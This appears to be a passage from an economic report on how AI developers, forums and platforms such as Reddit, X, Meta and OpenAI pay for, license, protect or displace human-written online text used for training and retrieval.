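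Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several defences against pressure from shareholders. The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to weigh shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. In Stein's terms, these arrangements make a hostile takeover very unlikely and give managers legal room to spend money on a shared resource.

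They still have reasons to care about the share price. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). If the managers sold that much every year, Stein's formula would put the minimum return on a hidden investment at between 34% and 83%. The company may also need more capital. Its earlier cash and the whole offering add up to about $212 billion, roughly a quarter of its computing commitments, and some of the offering's proceeds went to existing shareholders instead of the company. Revenue can cover part of the rest, but a company that expects to raise more money from investors can't ignore what they think of its growth.

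The filing's list of risks is a poor guide to what Anthropic would pay to prevent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the risks range from catastrophic harm to humanity to damage to the chief executive's reputation. Mowshowitz also points to a discussion of data retention problems with the Fable model, which is a separate issue from the supply of public text. A company can warn investors about a danger without spending anything to prevent it, and the warning helps protect the company from lawsuits.

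The desire for short-term profit doesn't explain the Anthropic offering well, because the company has made commitments that extend far into the future. The SpaceX offering is even weaker evidence of how patient AI developers are, because the money and the valuation also reflect the rocket business.

OpenAI has not listed its shares. It announced in June that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, so the public can't yet read its account of the risks. Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. By September, Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing and gave a different reason, that safety and alignment still needed work, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026).

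Both reasons could be true, and either would mean OpenAI gave up a chance to raise money quickly. But a company waiting for a higher valuation still has to show investors growth, and sending users to forums would make that harder.

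## Paying for human writing: licences, revenue shares and exchanges

Developers neglect forums partly because their rivals share the benefit, and a site can change that by refusing access to anyone who doesn't pay. In the earlier example, protecting a forum costs 1 and is worth 0.8 to each of five developers, so none pays while the threads are open to all. If the forum can shut out developers who don't pay, it can charge each one 0.25. The total of 1.25 covers the cost, and each developer still gains 0.55.

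The forum can charge for new threads and live access, but not for threads that developers copied years ago. The price also keeps out a small developer that would gain only 0.1 from the threads, even though its copying would have taken nothing from anyone else. The money helps to keep the forum human only if the owner spends it on that.

### What developers buy

Sites sell their text for training, for live retrieval, or for both. Selling for retrieval gives a site steadier income and more bargaining power than selling for training, because the developer needs continuing access to new pages. It also gives the site a reason to keep its threads up to date.

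Reddit (2026) told investors in July that AI developers use its posts to train models, to teach them how to talk in later training, to ground their answers through retrieval, and to serve as a search index. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said Reddit treats training, ordinary search links and AI Overviews as separate decisions.

These are some of the main deals:

| Seller | Buyer | Announced | Reported price |
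|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| Stack Overflow | Google, then OpenAI | February and May 2024 | Not disclosed |
| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
| The New York Times | Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |

The News Corp and New York Times prices come from the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns.

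Contributors to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia publish under licences that let anyone copy the text if they credit it. Because developers can download Wikipedia's articles for free, Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid service, sells fast and reliable delivery. Google became a customer in 2022, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have since joined. In its early years the service brought in less than $10 million a year, far less than the foundation raised in donations.

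### What Reddit earns

Reddit's accounts are the clearest evidence of what a discussion space can earn from AI developers. Reddit reports licence income under "other revenue", which also includes premium subscriptions, according to PPC Land's *reddit reaches 116 million daily users with 585m revenue in q3*. The yearly figures below come from the revenue note in Reddit (2026), and the quarterly figures come from The Next Web's *Reddit Q1 revenue jumps 69% to $663m, and shares rally 9%*, Reddit's July call, and Rijo (2026), *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*.

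| Period | Other revenue | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.2 million | 1.9% |
| 2024 | $114.7 million | 8.8% |
| 2025 | $140.0 million | 6.4% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $39 million | 5.9% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $43 million | 5.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $48 million | 5.4% |

The jump in 2024 came with the Google and OpenAI licences. Growth has picked up again in 2026, but much of this income may soon end. At the close of 2025, Reddit expected another $143.7 million from its existing long-term contracts, which are mainly content licences: $118.9 million in 2026 and only $24.8 million in 2027. An analyst on the July call said the renewals were due early in the new year. When asked whether Reddit might stop licensing to Google and OpenAI, Huffman said the range of outcomes was wide.

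Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) reports that Reddit has been debating whether to renew its licence with Google because AI search is taking its visitors. Reddit might not renew because the licence brings in only about $15 million a quarter, compared with $847 million from advertising in the third quarter of 2026. If Google's summaries reduced advertising revenue by 1.8%, Reddit would lose as much as Google pays. Reddit has warned that its daily users could fall by more than a tenth by the end of the year if search visits keep declining. Revenue would probably fall by less, because people who log in and use the app account for over 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience.

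These sums are tiny for the buyers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $91 billion of capital spending for 2025, most of it on servers and data centres. At that rate, it spends the yearly price of the Reddit licence in under six hours. Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, more than 5,000 times Reddit's other revenue for 2025.

The gap shows that a large developer could pay several times as much for forum text with little effect on its budget. It doesn't prove that developers pay too little, because chips are expensive to make, while another copy of a thread costs almost nothing, and a developer will pay only for what one more source adds to those it already has. In the earlier invented example, a programming forum was worth at most $50 million a year to a developer with $10 billion in revenue.

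### Who gets the money

Reddit shares none of its licence income with the people who wrote the posts, and they wouldn't get much if it did. Users added about a billion posts and comments between Reddit's first and second quarterly reports of 2026. Reddit's entire "other revenue" for the second quarter, which includes its licence income, would come to about 4 cents per post or comment. A payment that small is unlikely to persuade anyone to write a careful answer, though a site could offer larger rewards for a few valuable ones.

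Licence income can still support writing if the site's owner uses it to pay moderators, improve the software or show fewer adverts. But licensing deals can also put writers off. When Stack Overflow announced its deal with OpenAI in May 2024, some members deleted or defaced their own answers in protest, and the site suspended accounts. Gans expected this kind of resentment, and paying the owner does not reduce it.

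News publishers pay their journalists, so they can spend licence income directly on more reporting. Some picture libraries pay contributors a share of their licence income. Shutterstock, for example, has a fund for people whose work it uses to train AI.

### Charging by the page

Most forums are too small to negotiate with Google. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which blocks AI crawlers for many sites, announced an alternative called pay per crawl. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare replies with a "payment required" message and the site's price. If the crawler's operator accepts, Cloudflare delivers the page, collects the money and passes it to the site.

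This saves a lot of negotiation, but a price per crawl poorly reflects a site's losses, because a chatbot can use one copy of a page in thousands of answers. Suppose a thread gets 1,000 visits a month and earns $5 per thousand visits. If AI answers replace half the visits, the site loses $2.50 a month. A crawler that fetches the page twice a month would have to pay $1.25 each time to make up for that. At 1 cent a page, the site gets 2 cents a month. Few developers would pay $1.25 for a page if a hundred others offered much the same advice, though a site with rare information can demand more.

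Pay per crawl also depends on recognising crawlers. In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and several data-scraping firms, accusing them of taking its posts from Google's results pages. According to the complaint, Reddit had planted a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and its contents turned up in Perplexity's answers within hours. If that is right, companies that don't pay for a site's content can still get it through one that does.

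*Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Reddit plans to test showing its pages only to logged-in users, partly to stop scraping. Requiring a login would make Reddit's posts easier to sell but would remove them from the public web.

### The cost of not paying

A developer that refuses a licence and copies the text anyway risks a lawsuit. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. At the price Google agreed to, a three-year licence for Reddit's content cost $180 million. A developer that expected to pay $1.5 billion if it lost in court should prefer the licence once it put its chance of losing above 12%.

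But forums can't count on anything like that. The judge in the Anthropic case had ruled that training on books the company had bought was fair use, an exception to American copyright that allows some copying without permission. Anthropic's liability came from copies it had downloaded from pirate sites. As Dai and colleagues note, another judge ruled for Meta on very similar facts, including pirated books, but stressed that the writers who sued might have won with better evidence. The rulings leave developers unsure what they may copy, but neither establishes that they must pay to train.

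Forum posts are also a weaker basis for a claim than books. American law offers fixed damages only for works whose owners registered them in time, and hardly anybody registers a forum post. The copyright usually belongs to the member who wrote the post, so the site may have to rely on its terms of use instead, as Reddit did when it sued Anthropic in June 2025 over alleged scraping. The threat of a lawsuit therefore raises the price of books much more than that of forum posts.

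### Why a powerful buyer pays too little

Suppose the law did require developers to pay. Many economists would then expect writers and developers to agree on a sensible price, provided that negotiating was cheap. Dai and colleagues argue that the price would still be too low if the buyer had enough market power. In their model, each creator supplies an imperfect estimate of X, the best answer to a user's question:

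s_i = X + ε_i + β_i·η

Here ε_i is the creator's own error, which shrinks with effort, and η is an error that creators share, such as a fashionable opinion or a common prejudice. β_i measures how closely a creator follows the shared error, and is near zero for original creators and high for imitators. The developer sets a price for each unit of effort, and creators decide how hard to work. The developer then combines their estimates and earns revenue equal to the precision of the result.

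In a simple example, an effort of h costs an original creator h²/2. Their work overlaps with nobody else's, so every unit of effort adds precision worth 1. The combined gain to the creator and the developer is highest at h = 1, where another unit of effort would cost as much as it adds. But a creator offered a price of p per unit will supply an effort of p, so the developer's profit is p − p², which is highest at a price of 0.5. At that price, the creator supplies half the ideal effort, and the combined gain is 0.375 instead of 0.5.

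The developer gains less by restricting purchases from imitators than from original creators. Imitators' work overlaps, so when there are many of them, the value of another unit of effort falls with the square of the total they supply. The developer then buys about 79% of the ideal amount from them (the cube root of one half). Dai and colleagues call the difference between the two groups the "originality penalty". Original creators don't necessarily get a lower price than imitators, but they lose more relative to the ideal. This is a problem for a developer that wants reports of rare faults or unusual side effects.

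Competition between AI developers may raise the price of human writing less than competition between employers raises wages. Reddit can sell the same posts to every developer, so none of them has to outbid the others to get a copy.

The model fits journalists and paid specialists better than forum members. In the model, nobody makes any effort when the price is zero, yet Stack Overflow's members wrote millions of answers without pay. A forum could lose its writers because it has too few readers or too much machine-written text, even if developers paid a perfect price for its archive.

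### How a better model can lower the price

The "curse of precision" described earlier, in which a better AI tool makes people's writing more alike, also affects what a developer pays for that writing. Dai and colleagues show that the price of original work may then not rise even when such work is scarce.

Their developer can't tell original creators from imitators when it buys, so it pays everyone the same. As its model improves, imitators rely on it more and their work adds less. Eventually only original work is worth buying. If original work makes up a tenth of the supply, the developer loses money at any price above a tenth of what that work is worth. Original creators with better opportunities then leave.

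More imitation can't replace them. If only imitators remain, the precision K stays below a ceiling that satisfies

K(σ² + λK) = 1/β²,

however much they write. Here σ² is the spread of the shared error without AI, and λ is how much a better model adds to it. With σ² and β both equal to 1, the ceiling is 1 if writers ignore the AI (λ = 0), 0.5 if λ is 2, and 0.33 if λ is 6.

The result depends heavily on the single price. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that original creators wouldn't be driven out if the developer could recognise their work and pay more for it. They also assume the developer considers only its immediate profit, and one that planned further ahead might pay original writers enough to stay. Votes and accepted answers give buyers of a forum's posts some help in recognising good work, but a bulk licence for the whole site doesn't reward the members who did that work.

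### Bargaining as a group

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators at once, much as ASCAP and BMI collect payments for American songwriters. The intermediary can't simply demand the ideal price. In the example of the original creator, a price of 1 would lead the creator to make the full effort, but the developer would pay 1 for work worth 1 and have no reason to take part.

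The intermediary therefore combines a price per unit with a fixed sum. Suppose it pays the creator 1 for each unit of effort and takes back a fixed 0.25. The creator still works until another unit would cost 1, and receives 0.75 for work that cost 0.5. If running the intermediary costs nothing, the developer pays the same 0.75 for work worth 1. Each side gains 0.25, which is what the developer gained when it dictated the price and twice the creator's earlier gain of 0.125. With many creators, the intermediary divides their joint gain according to how much each one's work added, so original writers get more.

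To do this, it has to know how original everyone's work is and how much effort went into it. Dai and colleagues openly assume this and present the design as a benchmark. They expect creators would probably need an exemption from competition law to bargain together. Setting the price could also become harder over time. What readers pay for a newspaper article gives some guide to its value, but text written mainly for AI developers has no other market to compare with.

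In September 2025 Reddit, Yahoo and other companies backed Really Simple Licensing, a standard for stating the terms on which a crawler may use a page. Its founders also set up a collective to negotiate for sites. The collective could give small forums more bargaining power. But its members are sites, so writers would depend on each site's owner to pass the money on.

### When payment speeds up displacement

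Payment can also make it safe for a company to take a writer's audience. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace, such as a stock-photo site, that sells creators' work alongside an AI system trained on it. The model has two creators, one better than the other. Creators get a share of their own sales and leave if they can't cover their costs, taking their training data with them.

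If the marketplace doesn't pay for training data, it has to keep the price of creators' work low so that the weaker creator sells enough to stay. If it shares its AI revenue with both creators, that income can support the weaker one. The marketplace can then raise the price of creators' work, which pushes customers towards the AI, without losing any data.

The table works through one of the paper's examples using its formulas. The better creator has a quality of 0.7 and the weaker one 0.4, and creators receive 30% of the relevant revenue.

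| | Before AI | AI without payment for data | AI with payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of the weaker creator | 12.5% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Customers of the better creator | 42.5% | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Customers of the AI | – | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Weaker creator's income | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| Better creator's income | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.090 |
| Marketplace's profit | 0.106 | 0.429 | 0.389 |

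The AI has the same quality and price whether or not the marketplace pays for data. When the marketplace does pay, the weaker creator loses every remaining customer but earns about 15 times as much. Customers lose almost all their benefit, because creators' work becomes expensive and the AI's price equals the full value of its output to them. The total gain to everyone still rises by about 5%, because the AI matches customers' tastes better. In this example the marketplace earns more by not paying, so it would share its revenue only if the law required it.

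The difference grows as the AI improves. Luo and colleagues find that without payment, creators keep the same customers at the same price, whereas with payment the AI eventually takes the whole market. Creators regain some sales if the AI is hard to steer towards what a customer wants.

Part of this also applies to forums. Luo and colleagues cite Reddit as a platform that gets training rights as a condition of taking part. Reddit and Google have a similar bargain. Without a licence, Google has to send Reddit enough visitors to make it worthwhile for Reddit to keep its pages open. A large enough payment would let Google keep access to the posts while answering every question itself. The current $60 million a year is far too small for that, given what Reddit earns from advertising. This may be why payment hasn't ended the dispute.

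Other parts of the model don't apply to forums. A forum member has no sales to lose, and nobody sets a price for reading an answer. Leaving also withholds less than it does in the model, since developers keep the old posts and lose only future ones. The most important difference is that displaced creators in the model's marketplace keep supplying the same work, whereas a forum's readers also ask its questions, so if they leave there is nothing new to answer. A developer could then pay the owner in full and still receive fewer threads every year. A licence would protect the supply better if its price depended on how much new human writing the site produced, though the owner would then have a reason to pass off machine-written posts as human.

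### Sending questions instead of money

*From Competition to Collaboration*, by Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, proposes an exchange without money. An AI developer collects questions that its model can't answer well and offers some of them to a forum. The forum publishes those that suit its members, whose answers help train the next model. The paper rules out payment because members who answer for free may resent seeing the forum sell their work, and because a forum that depends on a developer's money may start to serve the developer's interests.

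The developer wants the questions its model has the most trouble answering, while the forum wants questions that attract readers. The developer doesn't want to reveal all its system's weaknesses, and the forum doesn't disclose exactly how it chooses questions. To see how much both sides lose as a result, the researchers simulated a year of weekly exchanges, using nearly 400,000 questions that people had posted on five Stack Exchange sites from July 2024 to July 2025. Each week the developer could offer 100 questions and the forum could publish up to 50.

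They measured a question's value to the developer by its perplexity (how poorly a language model predicted the question's opening words) and its value to the forum by its number of views. Across three small open models, the two measures were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.06. The table shows how much each side benefits under three ways for the developer to choose questions, as a share of what that side could get if both shared all their information.

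| How the developer chooses questions | Developer's benefit | Forum's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14–16% | 37% |
| The hardest for its model | 38–50% | 25–31% |
| Hard ones that the forum is likely to accept | 51–63% | 58–70% |

The last method works best for both sides. The developer trains a simple classifier on the forum's past decisions and multiplies each question's perplexity by its estimated chance of acceptance. Choosing only the hardest questions is worse even for the developer, because the forum rejects so many of them. The percentages are probably underestimates, since the researchers compared each side's result with its best result under any of several full-information methods.

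The simulation shows that the two sides can find questions they both value without revealing their methods, but not that the exchange would improve a model or revive a forum. Nobody trained a model on the answers, and a question can have high perplexity because it is badly written. The views were for questions that people had posted themselves, and members might be less willing to help if they knew that an AI company had sent the question. In practice, the questions would come from private chats, so the developer would need its users' permission and have to remove personal details.

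Even so, the exchange avoids the main drawback of selective response, which is turning users away. The developer can give a user its best answer and also send the question to the forum. Fifty questions a week would have added more than a fifth to the 969 that Stack Overflow received in September 2026. Rivals could still train on the published answers, and they would learn something about where the developer's model is weak. But free-riding is a much smaller obstacle when the developer gives up so little.

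## When the owner of a discussion space trains or sells to AI

If developers neglect forums because rivals share the benefit, a developer that owns a discussion space should protect it better. It can require readers to log in, forbid rivals to train on the posts, and keep the human writing for its own models. In the earlier example, protecting a forum costs 1 and is worth 4 to all developers together, so an owner that received the whole benefit would have a net gain of 3.

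But most large discussion spaces also live on advertising, and advertisers pay for human attention whether a person or a machine made the post that attracted it. The two sources of income don't always favour the same policy:

| Policy | Effect on advertising income | Effect on the posts' value as training data |
|---|---|---|
| Removing fake accounts | Usually good, since advertisers don't want to pay for bots' views | Good |
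| Deleting machine-written posts by real members | Bad if people liked the posts | Good |
| Adding labelled AI characters or generated videos | Good if people stay longer | Bad only if people post less, since the owner can filter out its own AI's output |
| Requiring a login to read | Bad, because casual visitors leave | Good, because rivals can't easily copy the posts |

Removing fake accounts helps both incomes, so it tells us little about an owner's motive. The other three policies are better evidence.

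### X and Grok

The closest match to the theory is X, formerly Twitter. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, absorbed X in March 2025, according to Social Media Today. SpaceX then bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, 2026). In its prospectus, SpaceX calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI. People post on X about 350 million times a day, and Grok can draw on the posts as they appear.

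X has tried to keep this supply to itself. In June 2025 it changed its developer terms to forbid outsiders from training large AI models on its posts. It still sells some data, and *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reports that licensing revenue grew by $88 million in 2025.

X has also acted against automated accounts. In July 2026 it removed 42,000 chatbot accounts, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). The next month it said it had found a network of about 200,000 Chinese bots, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Together these accounts equal about 0.04% of X's 550 million monthly users, and nobody outside the company knows how many bots remain.

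X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the site's core value was "an authentic pulse on humanity". Social Media Today connects the clean-up with SpaceX's promotion of X as a data source. That may be part of the reason, but Musk was campaigning against bots before he bought Twitter in 2022, and he didn't found xAI until 2023. An owner can also keep bots out of its training data without removing them from the site, because it can see when and from where each account logs in and leave suspicious ones out of the dataset.

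Retrieval gives X a stronger AI-related reason to remove them. Grok searches X while it answers, so a false post can reach Grok's users within minutes. SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, acknowledges allegations that Grok is vulnerable to "data poisoning", in which outsiders plant material to distort a model's answers.

X probably attracts some of the bots itself by sharing revenue with people whose posts get a lot of engagement, which gives them a reason to automate replies. X now uses Grok to find accounts that beg for engagement and remove them from the revenue-sharing scheme, according to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026).

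X has made its own AI, Grok, a participant in discussions. Anyone can tag it under a post and get a public reply. Grok's account is labelled, so xAI can filter out its replies and avoid contamination. The replies can still cause displacement, because readers may ask Grok questions they would otherwise have asked other members. This does less harm than a private chat, because other people can see the answer and correct it. SpaceX plans to build Grok further into X, partly so that more people will pay for it (SpaceX's *S-1/A*). Nobody has published figures on whether people reply to each other less as a result.

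Advertising currently brings in more revenue than data. X sold $1.8 billion of advertising in 2025, more than half of xAI's $3.2 billion revenue. A 5% fall in advertising would have cost $90 million, about as much as the increase in data licensing revenue.

SpaceX estimates the potential market at $600 billion for digital advertising and $22.7 trillion for business uses of AI. A company that believed those numbers would give up a lot of advertising revenue for a slightly better model. Keith Snyder, an analyst quoted in *Top analyst* (Osmonbekov, 2026), has "absolutely no idea" how SpaceX arrived at its total. The same article reports that only 3% of businesses use xAI, compared with 40% each for OpenAI and Anthropic.

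This weak position limits what ownership is worth. If Grok had 5% of the market in the earlier example, and the posts didn't draw users away from other chatbots, keeping the posts exclusive would be worth 0.2 to its owner instead of 4. That is well below the cost of 1. The owner could earn more by licensing the posts to larger developers, but then the data would no longer be exclusive.

Posts on X also can't supply everything Grok needs. SpaceX already had hundreds of millions of posts a day when it obtained an option in April 2026 to buy Cursor, which makes a coding tool, for $60 billion. It agreed to pay $10 billion in fees if it ended the agreement. One of its stated reasons for the deal was access to programmers' prompts and revisions, which are records of private work, though it also wanted Cursor's customers.

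### Meta's generated feeds

Meta has an even larger supply of posts. Its platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reached about 3.5 billion people a day in September 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Working on Social Media Network That Could Require Creepy Eye Scans*. Meta trains its models on adults' public posts and comments, and began doing so in the EU in May 2025, where users can object. Logins keep rivals from copying most of Facebook. If exclusive access were enough to make a company protect human conversation, Meta would be protecting it more carefully than anyone.

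Meta has repeatedly added AI-generated content to its platforms. In 2023 it created profiles for AI characters. Connor Hayes, a Meta executive, told the Financial Times in December 2024 that he expected such characters to exist on Meta's platforms much as ordinary accounts do. A few days later, users found and mocked some of the 2023 profiles, and Meta deleted them. In September 2025 it launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos.

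Meta's advertising revenue, about $196 billion in 2025, shows why it keeps trying. Suppose generated videos kept people watching for longer and raised this revenue by 1%, or nearly $2 billion a year. Reddit earned $140 million from AI licences and other non-advertising sources in 2025. Even if Meta's human posts were worth ten times that to its models, and the videos destroyed all of that value, Meta would still gain more than it lost. The 1% is invented, and Meta hasn't published the real effect, but a small percentage increase in advertising revenue can be worth more than a large loss of data.

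The loss of data may also be small. Meta knows which videos its own models made and can leave them out of its training data. When people write to an AI character, Meta gets new human text that no rival can copy. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the adverts and posts they see. The owner of a feed can therefore have less reason to keep it human, because it can separate the human material from the machine-made.

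Meta would lose more if generated videos led people to stop posting to each other. It also couldn't filter out machine-written posts that members don't disclose. An owner in Meta's position has a good reason to label everybody's AI content but much less reason to limit it.

### OpenAI's plan for a humans-only network

OpenAI owns no large discussion space, but it has considered building one. In September 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he had never taken the "dead internet theory" very seriously, but that there now seemed to be a lot of accounts run by language models. The theory, which dates from a 2021 forum post, holds that bots produce most online activity.

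A few days later, Altman described reading Reddit comments that praised Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and assuming they were fake, even though he knew the tool was growing fast. He blamed bots, but also people who had picked up the way chatbots write. Both remarks are impressions rather than measurements, and neither mentions training data.

In January 2026, Forbes' *OpenAI Wants To Create Biometric Social Network To Kill X's Bot Problem* reported that OpenAI was working on a social network for "real humans only". The team had fewer than ten people and was considering using Apple's Face ID or an iris scanner called the Orb to check that users were human. According to HODL FM's *Worldcoin jumps after OpenAI report*, OpenAI declined to comment and had set no launch date. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a launch.

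The Orb belongs to World, an identity project run by Tools for Humanity, which Altman co-founded in 2019 and chairs. The device photographs a person's irises and creates an encrypted record that the company says it can't read. People can prove their identity on the video service Zoom by using a phone camera and an app that checks them against this record. A blue badge then appears beside them on the call (Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*).

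OpenAI could want such a network for its human data or simply as a popular social product, or Altman could want customers for World. The evidence is weakest for the data motive. Gizmodo reports that members could have created and shared AI-generated images and videos. The network would therefore have verified who owned an account, but not whether the owner or an AI made the posts. A developer mainly interested in clean human data would care more about who or what made the posts.

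Altman's interest in identity checks is better documented. World had verified about 17 million people by January, far short of its goal of a billion, and had only 32 scanning sites in the United States. ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users, so an OpenAI network that required the Orb could have brought World many customers. World's cryptocurrency rose 27% after the Forbes report. But Biometric Update's *World token surges but biometric social media network is mostly more noise* points out that nobody had confirmed a formal link between the companies.

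World has since grown without the network. It raised $52 million in July, and its checks now work with the document-signing service Docusign, the dating app Tinder and Zoom (Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). Firms like these buy checks to prevent fraud and impersonation, and don't need a human web for that. World can sell more checks when people find it harder to tell humans from machines, so its business can benefit from contamination. Altman's role at World is therefore not evidence that OpenAI wants to prevent contamination.

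Forbes described the ban on bots as "a potential selling point", which fits the social-product explanation. Other companies see the same opportunity. In November 2026 Whoop, which makes fitness trackers, launched a social network whose members all have a "verified heartbeat" (Slashdot's *Whoop Launches a Social Network Where Every User Has a 'Verified Heartbeat'* (2026)). Whoop doesn't develop general-purpose language models, so it probably didn't launch the network because it needed web text.

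The social network that OpenAI did launch, the Sora app, was a TikTok-like feed of AI-generated videos released in September 2025. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that the company abandoned it in March 2026 because it used too much computing power, and it went offline on 26 April. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of wider cuts to "side projects" that needed many servers. If computing power is that scarce, a small humans-only network with uncertain benefits would also struggle to get resources, although text posts need far less computing power than video.

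### What proof of a person can prove

An iris scan can show that an account belongs to a person who has no other account, but that person can still paste in a chatbot's answers or let a bot use the account.

The check mainly makes it expensive to run large numbers of fake accounts. Suppose someone wants to run 1,000 bots on a site that allows one account per person. If people will rent out their verified identities for $20 each, the bots would cost $20,000. Most spammers earn too little from each account to cover that, but a government or a large company could easily afford it.

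Strict checks could also drive away the writers developers most need. A patient may describe a drug's side effects on a forum because nobody there knows who they are. World's encryption is meant to protect that anonymity, but several countries have investigated or temporarily banned its scans over privacy concerns. If patients stay away for fear of being identified, the forum will have fewer bots but also fewer of the reports that developers can't get elsewhere.

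### Reddit's two reasons to stay human

Reddit sells its members' conversations to the big chatbot developers and doesn't compete with them. After the University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview became public in 2025, Reddit banned the researchers' accounts and threatened legal action. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, then said Reddit would use outside services to check that members were human without learning their names.

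Advertising alone is enough to explain these measures. It brought in almost 18 times as much as Reddit's other revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a bot problem that cut advertising revenue by 6% would cost Reddit more than losing all its data licences. People also come to Reddit to hear from other people. Its co-founder Alexis Ohanian, who no longer works there, said in 2025 that "proof of life" was valuable for holding attention (Rogelberg (2025), in *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says 'so much of the internet is dead'*). Advertisers pay for that attention, though AI developers would pay for the same conversations.

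Reddit's treatment of machine-written posts by real members also fits an interest in advertising better than an interest in selling data. The company largely lets each community decide whether to allow them. A company concerned only with selling data would have more reason to ban them everywhere, though it would then have to rely on detectors that wrongly flag some human writing. Volunteer moderators do much of the enforcement and receive none of the advertising income or licence fees.

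Reddit's income from data better explains its plan to test a login requirement, which would lose it some advertising but make its posts harder to copy without paying. Reddit has a reason to keep bots out because of its advertisers, and selling data gives it a reason to keep out non-paying readers as well.

### What ownership changes

An owner can exclude free-riders and can detect bots better than any outside crawler. This removes the main obstacle to stewardship, but only within its own space. Its decisions there still depend on how much it earns from human posts compared with machine-made ones. Meta's advertising business is so large that the data from human posts would have to be extraordinarily valuable to change its decisions. X has more to gain from AI if SpaceX's forecasts are right, but its own chatbot is too small to use most of the data's value.

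Owning one discussion space can also reduce a developer's interest in preserving others, as a large store of private transcripts does. For example, owning X gives a developer no added reason to save Stack Overflow, and possibly weakens the reasons it already had.

A private space also can't replace the public web, even if all its members are human. Ohanian said in the same interview that the best information was already moving into group chats, and he expected verified-human networks to develop from them. Common Crawl can't copy what people write there, so small developers can't train on it. If a patient describes a rare side effect in a private space, the owner may be able to train its next model on the post, but another patient searching the web for the same symptom won't find it.
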